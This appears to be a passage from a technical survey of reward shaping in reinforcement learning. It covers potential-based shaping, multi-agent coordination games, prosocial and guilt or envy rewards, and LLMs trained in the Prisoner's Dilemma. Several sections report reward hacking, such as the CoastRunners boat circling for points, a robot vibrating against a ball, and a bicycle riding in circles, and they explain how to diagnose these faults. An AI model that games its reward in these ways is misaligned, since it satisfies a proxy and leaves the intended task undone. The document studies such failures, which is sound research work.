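| Mismatch | −10 | −15 | −15 | 30 |
| Play safe | 9 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

Both potentials lower every total by 5, so the ranking stays the same. The plain bonuses make a mismatch the best outcome.

Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the learners ended up matching 72% of the time. They always matched with the good potential, but with the bad one they settled on the safe branch and never matched. Learners with plain bonuses learned to mismatch, unlike any pair with a potential.

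The bad potential probably made a mismatch look attractive at first. The learners would then have collected a series of −10s, and the first player would have given up on the risky branch before the players learned to match. Learners with this potential also settled sooner, after 10,000 episodes compared with 29,000 without shaping. Speed of convergence is therefore a poor measure of a potential's value when several players learn at once.

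The good potential in this test marked the right answer. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* instead used hints that a designer might have without knowing the solution. The learners played RoboCup KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, and shaping encouraged them to keep a minimum distance from teammates or to take on specific roles.

### Potentials that change during training

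Some programs compute the potential automatically and revise it while the learner trains. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that the guarantees survive if the program always uses the potential that a state had when the learner entered it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t and t′ are the times the learner arrived in s and s′. Suppose a state has a potential of 20 when the learner enters, and the program raises it to 30 before the learner leaves. The learner receives γ × 20 on entering and must lose 20, not 30, on leaving. The two terms then cancel in the discounted sum, as they do for a fixed potential. However, no choice of starting Q-values can reproduce this kind of shaping, because they are set before training, when later changes to the potential are unknown.

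Devlin and Kudenko tested the result with potentials that never stopped changing. In a maze, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the learner entered a square. The learner still found the shortest route, 41 steps long, though it took longer to learn it than without shaping. This contradicted an earlier view that a learner could not converge until its potential stopped changing.

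They then returned to the coordination game, with the safe branch now worth 5 and only 500 episodes per run. Without shaping, the learners ended up matching less than 10% of the time. With random potentials they matched more often, even when the draws favoured a mismatch, and they never settled on mismatching. Random potentials contain no useful knowledge about the game, so the improvement must have come from disturbing exploration. To show that a heuristic is good, an experimenter therefore needs to compare it with a random potential as well as with no shaping.

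### A stake in the other player's payoff

A designer who wants an outcome that isn't an equilibrium has to change the game. The simplest way is a prosocial reward, which mixes the two players' payoffs:

reward = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × other's payoff

A player with w = 0 is selfish, and one with w = 0.5 values both players' payoffs equally. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player's reward is as follows.

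| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 5w |
| Defect | 5 − 5w | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5 − 5w, so w must be above 0.4. Against a defector, it is better if 5w > 1, so w must be above 0.2. This gives three ranges:

| Weight w | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Stable outcome if both players have this weight |
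|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| Between 0.2 and 0.4 | Defect | Cooperate | One cooperates and the other defects |
| Above 0.4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

A designer who adds only a little concern for others risks ending up in the middle range. At w = 0.3, each player's best move is the opposite of the other's, so two learners may well settle into one exploiting the other, with base payoffs of 5 and 0. Chance early in training would decide which one gets the 5. Their total of 5 is more than the 2 from mutual defection but less than the 6 from mutual cooperation.

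The two thresholds are (P − S)/(T − S) and (T − R)/(T − S). With the temptation payoff of 4 that Babes and colleagues used, both equal 0.25 and the middle range disappears.

Above the upper threshold, the player cooperates whatever the other does. Against a constant defector it earns a base payoff of 0 in every round, when it could earn 1 by defecting, and its opponent earns 5. This loss doesn't show up in its training reward. At w = 0.5 it receives 2.5 for being exploited and would receive only 1 for defecting, so it keeps cooperating.

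### When cooperation is already an equilibrium

A prosocial reward is less risky in a Stag Hunt, where two players choose between hunting a stag and foraging for mushrooms. Hunting gives the highest payoff if both players do it and the lowest to a player who hunts alone, while foraging is safe. The game has two equilibria, one where both hunt and one where both forage. Selfish learners often end up foraging, because even a little doubt that the partner will hunt makes hunting seem too risky.

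Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, used payoffs of 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and varied the payoff g for hunting alone. If a selfish player thinks its partner will hunt with probability p, it should hunt when

2p + (1 − p)g > 1, or p > (1 − g)/(2 − g)

With g = −2, a selfish player must be at least 75% sure that its partner will hunt before it hunts too. With w = 0.5, the threshold halves to 37.5%, because a prosocial player also counts the harm it does by leaving its partner to hunt alone. It is still an equilibrium for two such players to both forage. Like a good potential, the altered reward therefore keeps both equilibria and makes the better one easier to reach.

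Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the range of starting beliefs from which players end up hunting together grows with either player's weight. A designer who controls one player and cares only about that player's own payoff can therefore gain by making it prosocial.

In their simulations of this two-player game, one prosocial learner helped almost as much as two. The effect was less reliable in larger groups. When five players formed a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly increased the chance that everybody hunted, but a single player had little influence when all five were connected to each other. In another game, each player chose how much effort to make, and the lowest effort determined the project's success. Coordination in that game remained poor even when all five players were prosocial.

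The researchers also trained neural networks on 5 by 5 grids. In one game, Harvest, a player can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives both players 2 points. Making one learner prosocial was enough to help in Harvest, but it helped little in a grid version of the Stag Hunt, because the stag chases the nearest player. An untrained learner therefore usually runs into the stag alone and learns to avoid it, whether or not it is prosocial.

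Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial player in a social dilemma, and that a selfish player does better if its partner doesn't adapt enough to learn to hunt. Rewarding a learner for the other player's payoff can also slow learning, since much of that payoff doesn't depend on the learner's actions.

### Guilt, envy and fines

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a reward from behavioural economics that penalizes unequal payoffs:

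reward = own payoff − E × (others' average lead) − G × (own average lead)

Both averages are taken over all the other players. The first counts anyone who is not ahead as zero, and the second counts anyone who is not behind as zero. E is the weight on envy and G is the weight on guilt. Players in a gridworld seldom earn points at the same moment, so the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less.

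In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who exploits a cooperator finishes 5 points ahead, for a payoff of 5 − 5G. If G is above 0.4, this is less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector is worth −5E, which is always less than the 1 for mutual defection. Enough guilt therefore turns the dilemma into a kind of Stag Hunt, in which each player's best move is to match the other. A guilty player, unlike a prosocial one with a high weight, has no reason to keep cooperating with a constant defector.

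Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two gridworld dilemmas. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. In their version of Harvest, a different game from the one above, apples regrow only near other apples, so greedy picking permanently strips the orchard. In both games, a player can give up 1 point to fine another player 50.

Selfish learners did badly in both games. In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem. Two of the five players consistently cleaned the river, and the group earned a large return. Envy didn't help, because fining somebody doesn't clean the river. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement and envy a much larger one, even when only one player in five was envious. That player fined the others for taking too much. But each fine lowers the group's return by 51 points, the value of 51 apples, and fines cancelled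 a large part of the group's gain.

Timing explains some of the benefit. A player who picks too many apples gets them now and suffers the shortage much later, but guilt and fines follow almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. The signal therefore also worked as ordinary shaping, by giving players earlier feedback about the harm of overpicking.

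It also changed what the players wanted. In some smaller test games, players could press a button to move or remove apples, though selfish learners had no reason to do so. Guilty players used the button to give away their own apples, while envious players used it to destroy a richer neighbour's apples and gained nothing by it.

The safeguard against defectors in the matrix game did not extend to Cleanup, where guilt worked only if most of the group had it. Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

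### Paying players to reciprocate

In *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) criticize prosocial and inequity-averse rewards because these rewards give a player no way to restrain a selfish partner. Their own learner, the Reciprocator, earns an extra reward for returning favours and harms.

It first estimates the influence of each move, which is how much the move raised or lowered the other player's expected return compared with the mover's usual behaviour. It then keeps a balance B of the partner's influence on it minus its own influence on the partner. The extra reward at each step is

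B × (own influence on the partner)

If the partner has been helpful and B is 2, the Reciprocator gets a reward of 2 for a move that raises the partner's expected return by 1, and −2 for a move that lowers it by 1. If B is −2, the signs reverse and the Reciprocator is rewarded for retaliating.

Zhou and colleagues tested it in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, where mutual cooperation earns each player −1 and mutual defection −2. Its opponents included an ordinary selfish learner and MFOS, which first practises steering a learning opponent over many complete training runs. Each entry is the average payoff of the player named on the left.

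| Player | Against Reciprocator | Against selfish learner | Against MFOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| Selfish learner | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.88 |
| MFOS | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.01 |

Two selfish learners defected almost always, but a selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to cooperate. MFOS exploited the selfish learner heavily but gained only a small advantage over the Reciprocator.

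Zhou and colleagues also used Coins, a gridworld game in which players earn 1 point for each coin they pick up. If a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Players who pick up every coin they see average zero points. Two Reciprocators soon learned to leave each other's coins alone and earned about 8 points per 32 steps. A selfish learner took more coins of its own colour when it played with a Reciprocator.

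The reciprocal reward has a weakness that caused cycles in one version of the dilemma. Once a partner cooperates reliably, its cooperation no longer differs from its usual behaviour, so its measured influence falls to zero. The reciprocal reward fades, and the Reciprocator starts to exploit its partner. The partner then defects more, the reciprocal reward returns, and both go back to cooperating. By the same logic, a constant defector would have no measured influence. The Reciprocator would probably follow its base reward and defect, so it should lose little, but the published tests used opponents that learn and did not cover this case.

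### Language models in the dilemma

Language models learn from human writing, so they might bring cooperative habits to a game. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether these habits persist through reinforcement learning. They trained several open models on two bargaining games and on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for which they removed the game's name and relabelled the moves A and B.

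In one bargaining game, players divide hats, books and balls that they value differently. Suppose there is one hat, worth 10 to the first player and 1 to the second, and one book, worth 1 to the first and 10 to the second. Each player states what it wants, and if they ask for more of an item than there is, the game splits it in proportion to their requests. If each asks only for its favourite, both get 10. If both ask for everything, both get 5.5. If only one asks for everything, it gets 10.5 and the other gets 5. These payoffs again form a Prisoner's Dilemma. The other bargaining game, Trust-and-Split, adds private information and lets the players exchange messages before they divide coins.

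When each model trained on its own payoff, average rewards in all three games fell to the level of greedy play. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model without this training, cooperated too readily when run on a low reasoning setting, and the greedy models exploited it.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) changed the reward instead. They trained a small model, Gemma2-2b-it, on the repeated dilemma with rewards based on moral theories. A utilitarian reward adds up both players' payoffs, equivalent to w = 0.5, so cooperating is the best move in every round. A deontological reward penalizes breaking a rule, such as a ban on defecting against a player who has just cooperated. This rule allows the model to defect against a player who has just defected.

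Tennant and colleagues report that some of the strategies carried over to other matrix games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game, and the training too long, to prove that the model had learned anything general. The objection is reasonable, because a model that had only learned to cooperate would look utilitarian in any game where cooperation maximizes the total. A better test would be a game in which maximizing the total requires a different move. If the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 5, for example, one player defecting on a cooperator would produce a total of 7, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation. The evidence for transfer so far covers only small matrix games, not the messier situations in which people might use such models.

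Piche and colleagues kept each model's own payoff as its reward and changed the learning rule. Their method, Advantage Alignment, starts from the advantage of a move, which is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

β × γ × (other's advantage now) × (discounted sum of own past advantages)

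The constant β sets the strength of the term. The term reinforces moves that help the other player when recent play has gone well for the model, and moves that hurt the other player when it has gone badly. This closely resembles the Reciprocator's reward, which also multiplies a record of the past by the present effect on the other player. The model needs the other player's rewards during training but not afterwards.

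Models trained this way earned higher joint payoffs in all three games. Piche and colleagues also froze one of these models and trained a selfish learner against it. The selfish learner failed to exploit the frozen model and moved towards cooperation.

### An aim or a shortcut?

Researchers disagree about whether cooperation under an altered reward counts as a success. A company that runs a fleet of delivery robots may want to maximize the fleet's total payoff. If so, a reward that adds up the robots' payoffs correctly represents the task, just as a collision penalty does in navigation, and rewarding each robot only for its own payoff would be a mistake.

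Other researchers want to explain how cooperation arises from self-interest. Hughes and colleagues argue that maximizing the joint payoff "assumes away the problem" they want to study, and the threshold calculation supports them. When w is above 0.4, cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma earns a learner more whatever its partner does. The learner only has to find out which move earns more, so its cooperation is not evidence of trust or reciprocity.

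The rewards Hughes and colleagues use are open to a similar objection, since guilt also changes the payoffs. They reply that many people dislike unequal outcomes, as laboratory experiments have found. They add that a player may not have access to the group's reward. But their own players need to observe everyone's recent rewards, which reduces this practical advantage.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that giving both players a reciprocal reward could be seen as turning the dilemma into a cooperative game. They reply that the reward encourages players to influence each other and doesn't reward cooperation as such. This is fair, because a Reciprocator gets as much reward for harming a harmful partner as for helping a helpful one. Advantage Alignment doesn't change the reward, but its extra term steers learning in much the same way. A rule against altered rewards would therefore allow Advantage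 Alignment and exclude the Reciprocator, largely because the Reciprocator puts in its reward the same product that Advantage Alignment puts in its extra term.

The choice of test matters more than where the designer makes the change, and it depends on who controls the other players. If one designer controls all the players, the test should score their total base payoff, and two players with w = 0.5 pass by earning 3 each per round. If players the designer doesn't control may join, the test should score each player on its own base payoff, both against constant defectors and against selfish learners that train against it. A player with w = 0.5 fails this test because it earns nothing in every round against a constant defector.

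## The cases compared: gains in speed and changes in behaviour

Designers add rewards to speed up learning or to change what the learner does, but a reward meant only for speed often changes behaviour too. The table shows results from the main experiments for both speed and behaviour. "Exact potential" means potential-based shaping that follows the formula exactly, or the equivalent starting Q-values.

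| Case | Heuristic | Form of reward | Measured gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world (Ng and colleagues) | Being nearer the goal, or having more flags, is better | Exact potential | "Substantial" cut in learning time | None in the best policy |
| Foraging robots (Matarić) | Get nearer home, or farther from other robots | Fixed amount per update | From about 60% of the correct policy to at least two thirds | None reported |
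| Simulated foraging (Balch) | Pick up objects and carry them to the bin | Rewards for events and progress | Stable policy sooner in teams of eight | No significant difference in objects collected |
| Point-goal navigation (Wijmans and colleagues) | Shorter remaining path | Change in distance | No unshaped baseline | Not tested |
| Crowd navigation (Soualhi and colleagues) | Avoid discomforting people | Change in a discomfort score | Corridor success from 72% to 74%, or from 60% to 80% | Wider berth, longer paths |
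| Driving (Jaeger and colleagues, on Roach) | Right speed, position and orientation | Sum of terms at every step | No unshaped baseline | Some cars waited at green lights |
| Bicycle ride (Randløv and Alstrøm) | Head for the goal | Reward for approach, no penalty for retreat | No unshaped baseline | Rode in circles |
| Path following (Weyrer and colleagues) | Stay upright | Half of each step's reward | A loss: two of five runs finished training, against five of five | Leaning into bends cost reward |
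| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (Babes and colleagues) | Value of each state if both play Pavlov | Exact potential | 25th percentile of payoff from 1.507 to 2.253, median unchanged | Play closer to Pavlov |
| Coordination game (Devlin and Kudenko) | Which joint outcome looks promising | Exact potential | Matching from 72% to 100% with a good potential, to 0% with a bad one | A different equilibrium |
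| Cleanup and Harvest (Hughes and colleagues) | Unequal payoffs are bad | Penalties for guilt and envy | Higher group return | Players cleaned the river or fined each other |

In three of these cases, nobody ran the same learner without a progress reward, so we can't calculate a speed-up from the experiments. Most of the other rows report a score after a fixed amount of practice, which depends on both how fast the learner improved and how good it could eventually become.

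Among the single learners, all the changes in behaviour came from rewards that were not exactly potential-based. The theorem predicts this, but the table has only one single-learner case with an exactly potential-based reward, and it was an easy one.

### How far ahead a learner must look

The theorem covers which policies are best but not how quickly a learner finds one. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) points out that most earlier theory on potential-based shaping had the same focus.

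Adam Laud and Gerald DeJong studied speed instead. Their central idea is the reward horizon, the number of steps a learner must look ahead to tell good actions from bad ones. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact definition. Let Q_H(s, a) be the best return from action a if only the next H steps count, and let V_H(s) be the highest such value in state s. Q and V are the same quantities with all later rewards included. The reward horizon is the smallest H for which

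V_H(s) − Q_H(s, a) ≤ ε implies V(s) − Q(s, a) ≤ 2ε

An action that looks nearly best over H steps must then be nearly best for the whole task. Laud attaches probabilities to both inequalities because a learner estimates these values from noisy samples. The condition has to hold only in what he calls a critical region, the states that some near-optimal policy can reach from the start.

The horizon at the start of the 100-step corridor is 100 when the only reward is at the end. Using the true values as the potential reduces it to 1, because every wrong step then brings an immediate penalty.

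Laud proved a bound on learning time for an algorithm that explores every way of acting over the next H steps, chooses an action for the current state and moves on. Its learning time depends on the size of the critical region but not on the total number of states. The horizon, H, has by far the largest effect. With four actions and no randomness, there are 4ᴴ sequences to try, or 4 for a horizon of 1 and about a million for a horizon of 10. Laud notes that this overstates the learning time needed in a grid, where only 2H² + 2H + 1 squares lie within H steps, so a learner that pooled what it knew about each square could learn far faster.

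Few people would use this algorithm, so Laud also tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning. The learner had to cross a 100 by 100 grid from corner to corner, and one move in five went astray. He divided the grid into diagonal bands H steps wide and gave all the squares in a band the same potential, except those on its first diagonal, where he used the true values. The learner therefore got accurate feedback only about once every H steps. Over 100 trials for each setting, learning slowed with every increase in H from 1 to 10. When H was 198, the distance between the corners, shaping made almost no difference. The trend was less regular in between, and some of the curves for H from 100 to 150 crossed. Laud attributes this to the grid's narrowing towards the goal, which meant that a wider band also brought a larger reward for crossing it.

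In another test he started the Q-values at random between −75 and 75. Without shaping, the learner needed about 19 million actions before its policy reached the goal in under 5,000 steps. With rewards based on the true values, it was within a few hundred steps of the best policy after 2 million actions. This was more than nine times faster, but the rewards already contained the solution.

The horizon helps to explain several rows of the table. Matarić's homing estimator indicated within one update whether a robot was going the right way, whereas a delivery might be minutes away. Balancing a bicycle needs no shaping because a fall follows a mistake within a second or two.

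### When the heuristic approximates the true values

A short horizon spares the learner from looking far ahead. Shaping can also spare it from looking in the wrong places, and Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, worked out how much experience this saves. They assume that the designer supplies an estimate Ṽ(s) of the value of each state that may be too low, but by no more than a factor β:

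Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

V* is the true value under the best policy. With β = 1 the estimate is perfect, and with β = 2 it may be half the true value.

The learner builds a model of the task by counting where each action leads. It plans with this model and adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried, so that it explores deliberately rather than at random. The estimate Ṽ sets the size of this bonus, which would otherwise depend on the length of the episode, and caps the learner's own value for each state at βṼ(s).

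The cap lets the learner rule out whole regions. Suppose that the best policy earns 10 from a fork, and that turning right earns no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 4. If β is 1.5, the cap on that state is at most 1.5 × 4 = 6. This is less than 10, so a few visits are enough to establish that right is worse than left, and the learner never explores what lies beyond. If β is 3, the cap may be as high as 12, and the learner may have to explore the right-hand side.

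Gupta and colleagues state their result as a bound on regret, the total amount by which the learner's policies fall short of the best policy over T episodes. Leaving out logarithms, the main term is

H β M √(nAT)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode (not the reward horizon), M is the largest value of Ṽ, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of states that the estimate cannot rule out. The bound without shaping has H in place of βM and the total number of states in place of n. For long training, halving n therefore halves the number of episodes needed to reach a given average regret, and halving βM cuts that number to a quarter. The bound with shaping also has a term for the regret incurred while ruling states out, which grows only with the logarithm of T.

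The bound requires a task with a finite table of states, episodes of fixed length and rewards between 0 and 1, and the learner must know the reward function in advance. The designer need not know β, because a second procedure can choose among several candidate values during training. The bound describes how much the designer's knowledge helps when an algorithm uses it well. The learner never receives an extra reward F, so the result doesn't carry over to a Q-learner that gets a bonus for every step towards the goal.

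In simulations, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the true values by random factors to make imperfect estimates. The gain from shaping was large in a double corridor, where the learner started in the middle and could rule out the half without the goal. It was much smaller in a single corridor, where all exploration leads the same way. The single corridor was the standard example of slow learning without shaping because a random walker wastes thousands of steps in it. But even without shaping, a learner that seeks out untried actions walks through it with little delay. Part of the gain attributed to shaping in experiments may therefore be a gain over poor exploration.

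A designer may also be able to get the estimates from data. *Learning Upper–Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) computes an upper and a lower bound on each state's value from earlier recordings and uses them in the same framework. In small artificial tasks, the learner did significantly better than the standard algorithm without shaping.

### Misleading heuristics that leave the best policy alone

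A potential can preserve the best policy and still delay its discovery. Suppose a learner with γ = 1 and α = 0.1 starts at a fork where each branch has one square, after which the episode ends. The final reward is 0 on the left and 1 on the right. A designer wrongly gives the left square a potential of 10 and everything else 0. Turning left now adds 10 to the reward and the next step subtracts 10, so the total is still 0 for left and 1 for right.

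If Q-values start at zero, the learner discovers the loss gradually. After n trips to the left, its Q-value for turning left is n × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. This peaks at 3.9 after nine or ten trips and doesn't fall below 1, the true value of turning right, until the 35th. If the learner makes a random turn in one episode out of ten, it takes roughly 75 episodes to prefer the right branch. Without shaping, it chooses at random until one branch looks better, which takes about four episodes.

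The reward horizon explains why straight-line distance is a poor guide around walls. The robot that faces a wall with a doorway 6 metres to the side earns 1 point by moving up to the wall. The detour earns more than that only once the robot is within 1 metre of the goal, about 45 steps into a 49-step trip. The heuristic hardly shortens the horizon, and it favours the wrong choice for most of those 45 steps.

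The harm from a poor estimate depends on how many routes lead to the goal. In the simulations by Gupta and colleagues, only a very poor estimate did much harm on an open grid, because there were many routes. In the corridors, which had only one or two, poor estimates along the route hindered the learner considerably.

### Why behaviour changed

The circling bicycle earned its reward again on every lap. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known faults of this type to shaping rewards that do not come from a potential. In one case, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer, and it learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. A potential of 1 when the robot is in contact with the ball, and 0 otherwise, would remove the incentive because, with no discount, the robot would gain 1 each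 time it made contact and lose 1 each time it broke contact.

Penalties can teach a learner to avoid the task. If a robot is penalised for collisions and collides on most trips, it gets more reward by standing still. A bicycle rider penalised for heading the wrong way may likewise get more reward by falling over. If the penalty is part of the base reward, shaping with an exact potential doesn't fix this, and the designer must change the penalty or give the learner an easier start.

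A learner can satisfy some proxies without doing the task. Cook's simulated bicycle could stay upright by doing stunts almost on the spot. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes the best-known example, an OpenAI agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average about 20% more than human players.

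The boat was in a reward cycle even though nobody had added a shaping reward. The score was the agent's only reward, so by the definitions used here it was the base reward, and circling was a good policy under it. Adding a potential would have left this fault in place. The remedy was to write a base reward for finishing the race, perhaps with the targets as hints.

In the coordination game, the good and bad potentials both left the ranking of outcomes unchanged, but they led the learners to different equilibria. Checking the returns would reveal no fault in the shaping reward, so a designer can find out how it changes behaviour only by training the learners together many times.

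### When an ending pays

The guarantee for potentials assumes that the shaping rewards add the same amount to every run from a given start. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows how this fails when an episode ends. After N steps, the sum has telescoped to

shaped return = base return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term depends only on where the episode starts, but the middle term depends on where it ends, and therefore on what the learner did. Unless Φ is zero at that final state, the learner receives an extra reward for ending there.

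Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal, with Φ equal to minus the distance and γ = 1. The base reward is 10 for arriving, −5 for crashing and 0 for standing still until time runs out.

| Run | Base return | Shaped, potential kept at the end | Shaped, potential zero at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Crashes 2 m from the goal | −5 | 3 | 5 |
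| Crashes 8 m from the goal | −5 | −3 | 5 |

If the designer keeps the ordinary potential at the end of a run, a robot that crashes 2 metres from the goal gets 6 more reward than one that crashes 8 metres away, and more than one that stands still. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, shaping adds exactly 10 to the total reward of every run, so their ranking stays the same.

Grześ gives a starker example, with two exits next to the same state. The first has a base reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a base reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Entering the second exit yields γ × 1,000, against 100 + γ × 10 for the first, so the learner prefers the wrong exit for any γ above about 0.1. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last step alone doesn't help, because the potential of the state before it remains in the sum. Grześ instead sets the potential to zero wherever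 an episode ends, including at a time limit. The same state keeps its normal potential in episodes that pass through it. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* include an equivalent correction for the last step in their version of the theorem.

With several learners, a nonzero potential in the final state can create a Nash equilibrium. In the coordination game, the reward for a mismatch is 20 lower than for a match. Without discounting, if the mismatch state keeps a potential of more than 20, a mismatch becomes the best outcome for both players, so neither gains by changing its policy alone.

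Müller and Kudenko found on their grid that setting the potential to zero at a time limit can mislead the learner. When each step gave a reward of −1 and γ was 0.95, the constant that suited Q-values starting at zero lowered all the potentials by 20. Ending an episode anywhere then added a reward of nearly 20, even if the episode had only reached the 250-step limit. Some runs got stuck returning to the square where an earlier episode had stopped. Shaping still preserves the optimal policy if the learner can observe the time, but this learner observed only its position and attributed the added reward to the square. If the time limit is used only for training and isn't part of the task, a designer can avoid the added reward by having the learner update its values as if the episode had continued.

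### Short training and neural networks

The theorem compares policies by their true returns, and the comparison also holds among only those policies that a neural network can represent. But a learner works with estimates and stops after finite practice, so what it has learned by then can depend on features of the potential that do not affect which policy is best.

One such feature is the size of a step. Müller and Kudenko show that with a positive potential, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential earns a negative shaping reward. For example, on a 25 by 25 grid with γ = 0.95, the potential might rise evenly from 0 in the far corner to 1 at the goal, 48 steps away. Each correct step then raises the potential by about 0.021. Within 28 steps of the goal, every correct step except the last earns a negative reward. Wrong steps earn even less, so a learner that has tried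 both will choose correctly. But if its Q-values start at zero, a correct step it has tried looks worse than an untried one.

Their remedy is a potential that grows exponentially. If the designer replaces Φ with 32^Φ, a correct step multiplies the potential by about 1.075. Since 0.95 × 1.075 is more than 1, every correct step before the last now earns a positive reward, however close the learner is to the goal, while every wrong step still earns a negative one.

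Multiplying the potential by a constant cannot make up for badly chosen starting Q-values. If the reward at the goal is 1 and the Q-values start at zero, the potential next to the goal must be below 1, or the total reward for stepping into the goal will be negative and discourage the learner from finishing. This limit did not affect Laud's experiments because he chose rewards that matched the true values. Adding a constant to the potential is more flexible, but it changes the reward for ending an episode.

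Müller and Kudenko tested the effect of adding a constant to the potential in Cart Pole, where a learner moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The learner received a reward of 1 for every step until the pole fell or the cart left the track, and the potential was higher the straighter the pole stood. They trained neural networks ten times with each of several potentials that differed only by a constant. The networks learned faster and reached better policies than without shaping when the constant lowered each step's reward or left it unchanged, but failed almost completely when the constant raised it.

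The rule for endings suggests why. With γ = 0.99, raising each step's reward by 1 requires lowering the potential by 100, so dropping the pole gives an extra reward of 100 at once. An endless series of extra 1s is also worth 100 after discounting, so the extra rewards would give a perfect learner no reason to drop the pole. A new learner, however, compares only the immediate rewards of 100 and 1. The right starting values would correct this, but a network can't be relied on to keep them, because training it on some states changes its values for states it has never visited.

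Programs that learn the potential carry a further risk. Laud describes a program that raises each subgoal's potential a fixed amount above the previous subgoal's. If the subgoals form a loop, their potentials rise forever and the learner never settles on a policy.

### Checks a designer can run

The simplest check is to record the policy's score on the base reward alone throughout training. The pacing walker's shaped return rises while its base return stays at zero, so the two curves separate early. To measure a gain in speed, the designer also needs a learner trained without shaping for the same number of steps, and ideally another shaped with a random potential. The check cannot expose a bad base reward. The boat's score was excellent, so somebody had to watch it race to find the problem.

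Before training, a designer can **sum the shaping rewards round loops**. Slides from a course at Brown University (2024) give the test for tasks without a discount: the shaping rewards round any closed loop of states must add up to zero. In a small table a program can check this directly, and in a large task it can search recorded runs for places where the learner came back to nearly the same state. With a discount, even an exact potential can fail this test, so the designer should compare totals instead. If one round takes n steps and has a discounted reward of L, going round forever earns

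L / (1 − γⁿ)

For the walker that paces in front of the goal, n is 2 and L is 0.99, so the result is nearly 50, compared with 2 for stepping into the goal.

**Comparing the returns of known good and bad runs** also helps. The designer writes down a few runs, such as a quick success, a slow success, a crash near the goal and a run that never moves, and ranks them by hand. A few lines of code then rank them by return, with and without the shaping reward. The table of crashing robots is such a test, and it reveals the missing zero at the end without any training. For tasks with random outcomes, the order alone is not enough. If one reward gives three runs returns of 0, 5 and 10 and another gives them 0, 9 and 10, the order is the same, but only under the second reward is a certain middle result better than an even chance of the best or the worst. Skalse and colleagues study the general question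 of which differences between two rewards matter for a given use. For training a policy, these are the differences that change which policies are best.

Finally, the designer can **remove the shaping late in training** and let the learner continue on the base reward, much as Skinner stopped feeding an animal for early approximations. If the shaping came from a potential Φ, a Q-learner's table has settled at the true values minus Φ, so the designer should add Φ(s) to every entry for state s when removing the shaping. Otherwise the learner must relearn those differences, and its behaviour may get worse for a time even though the shaping did no harm.

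If the policy stays the same or improves after the extra reward is removed, the reward was no longer needed. If the policy gets much worse, the learner may be unstable, or the reward may have been defining the task. The bicycle policy would probably fail this test, because its heading reward in effect defined the ride to the goal. A designer who keeps such a reward should judge it as part of the task.
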